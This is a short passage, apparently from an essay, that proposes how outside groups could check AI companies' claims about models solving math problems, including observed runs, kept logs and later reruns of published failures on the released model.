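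If companies won't stop, outsiders could still check some of their claims. An independent group could choose the problems, watch the company run the unreleased model on them and keep the log. The company could also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Once the model is public, anyone could run it on a random sample of them with the original prompts. The solved problems wouldn't work for this test because their proofs are online, but most of the failures should still be open. If the released version solved many of them at the same budget, bad luck in the original run or later training would explain much of the difference. If a larger budget was enough to solve them, the model had been capable of more than the first report showed.
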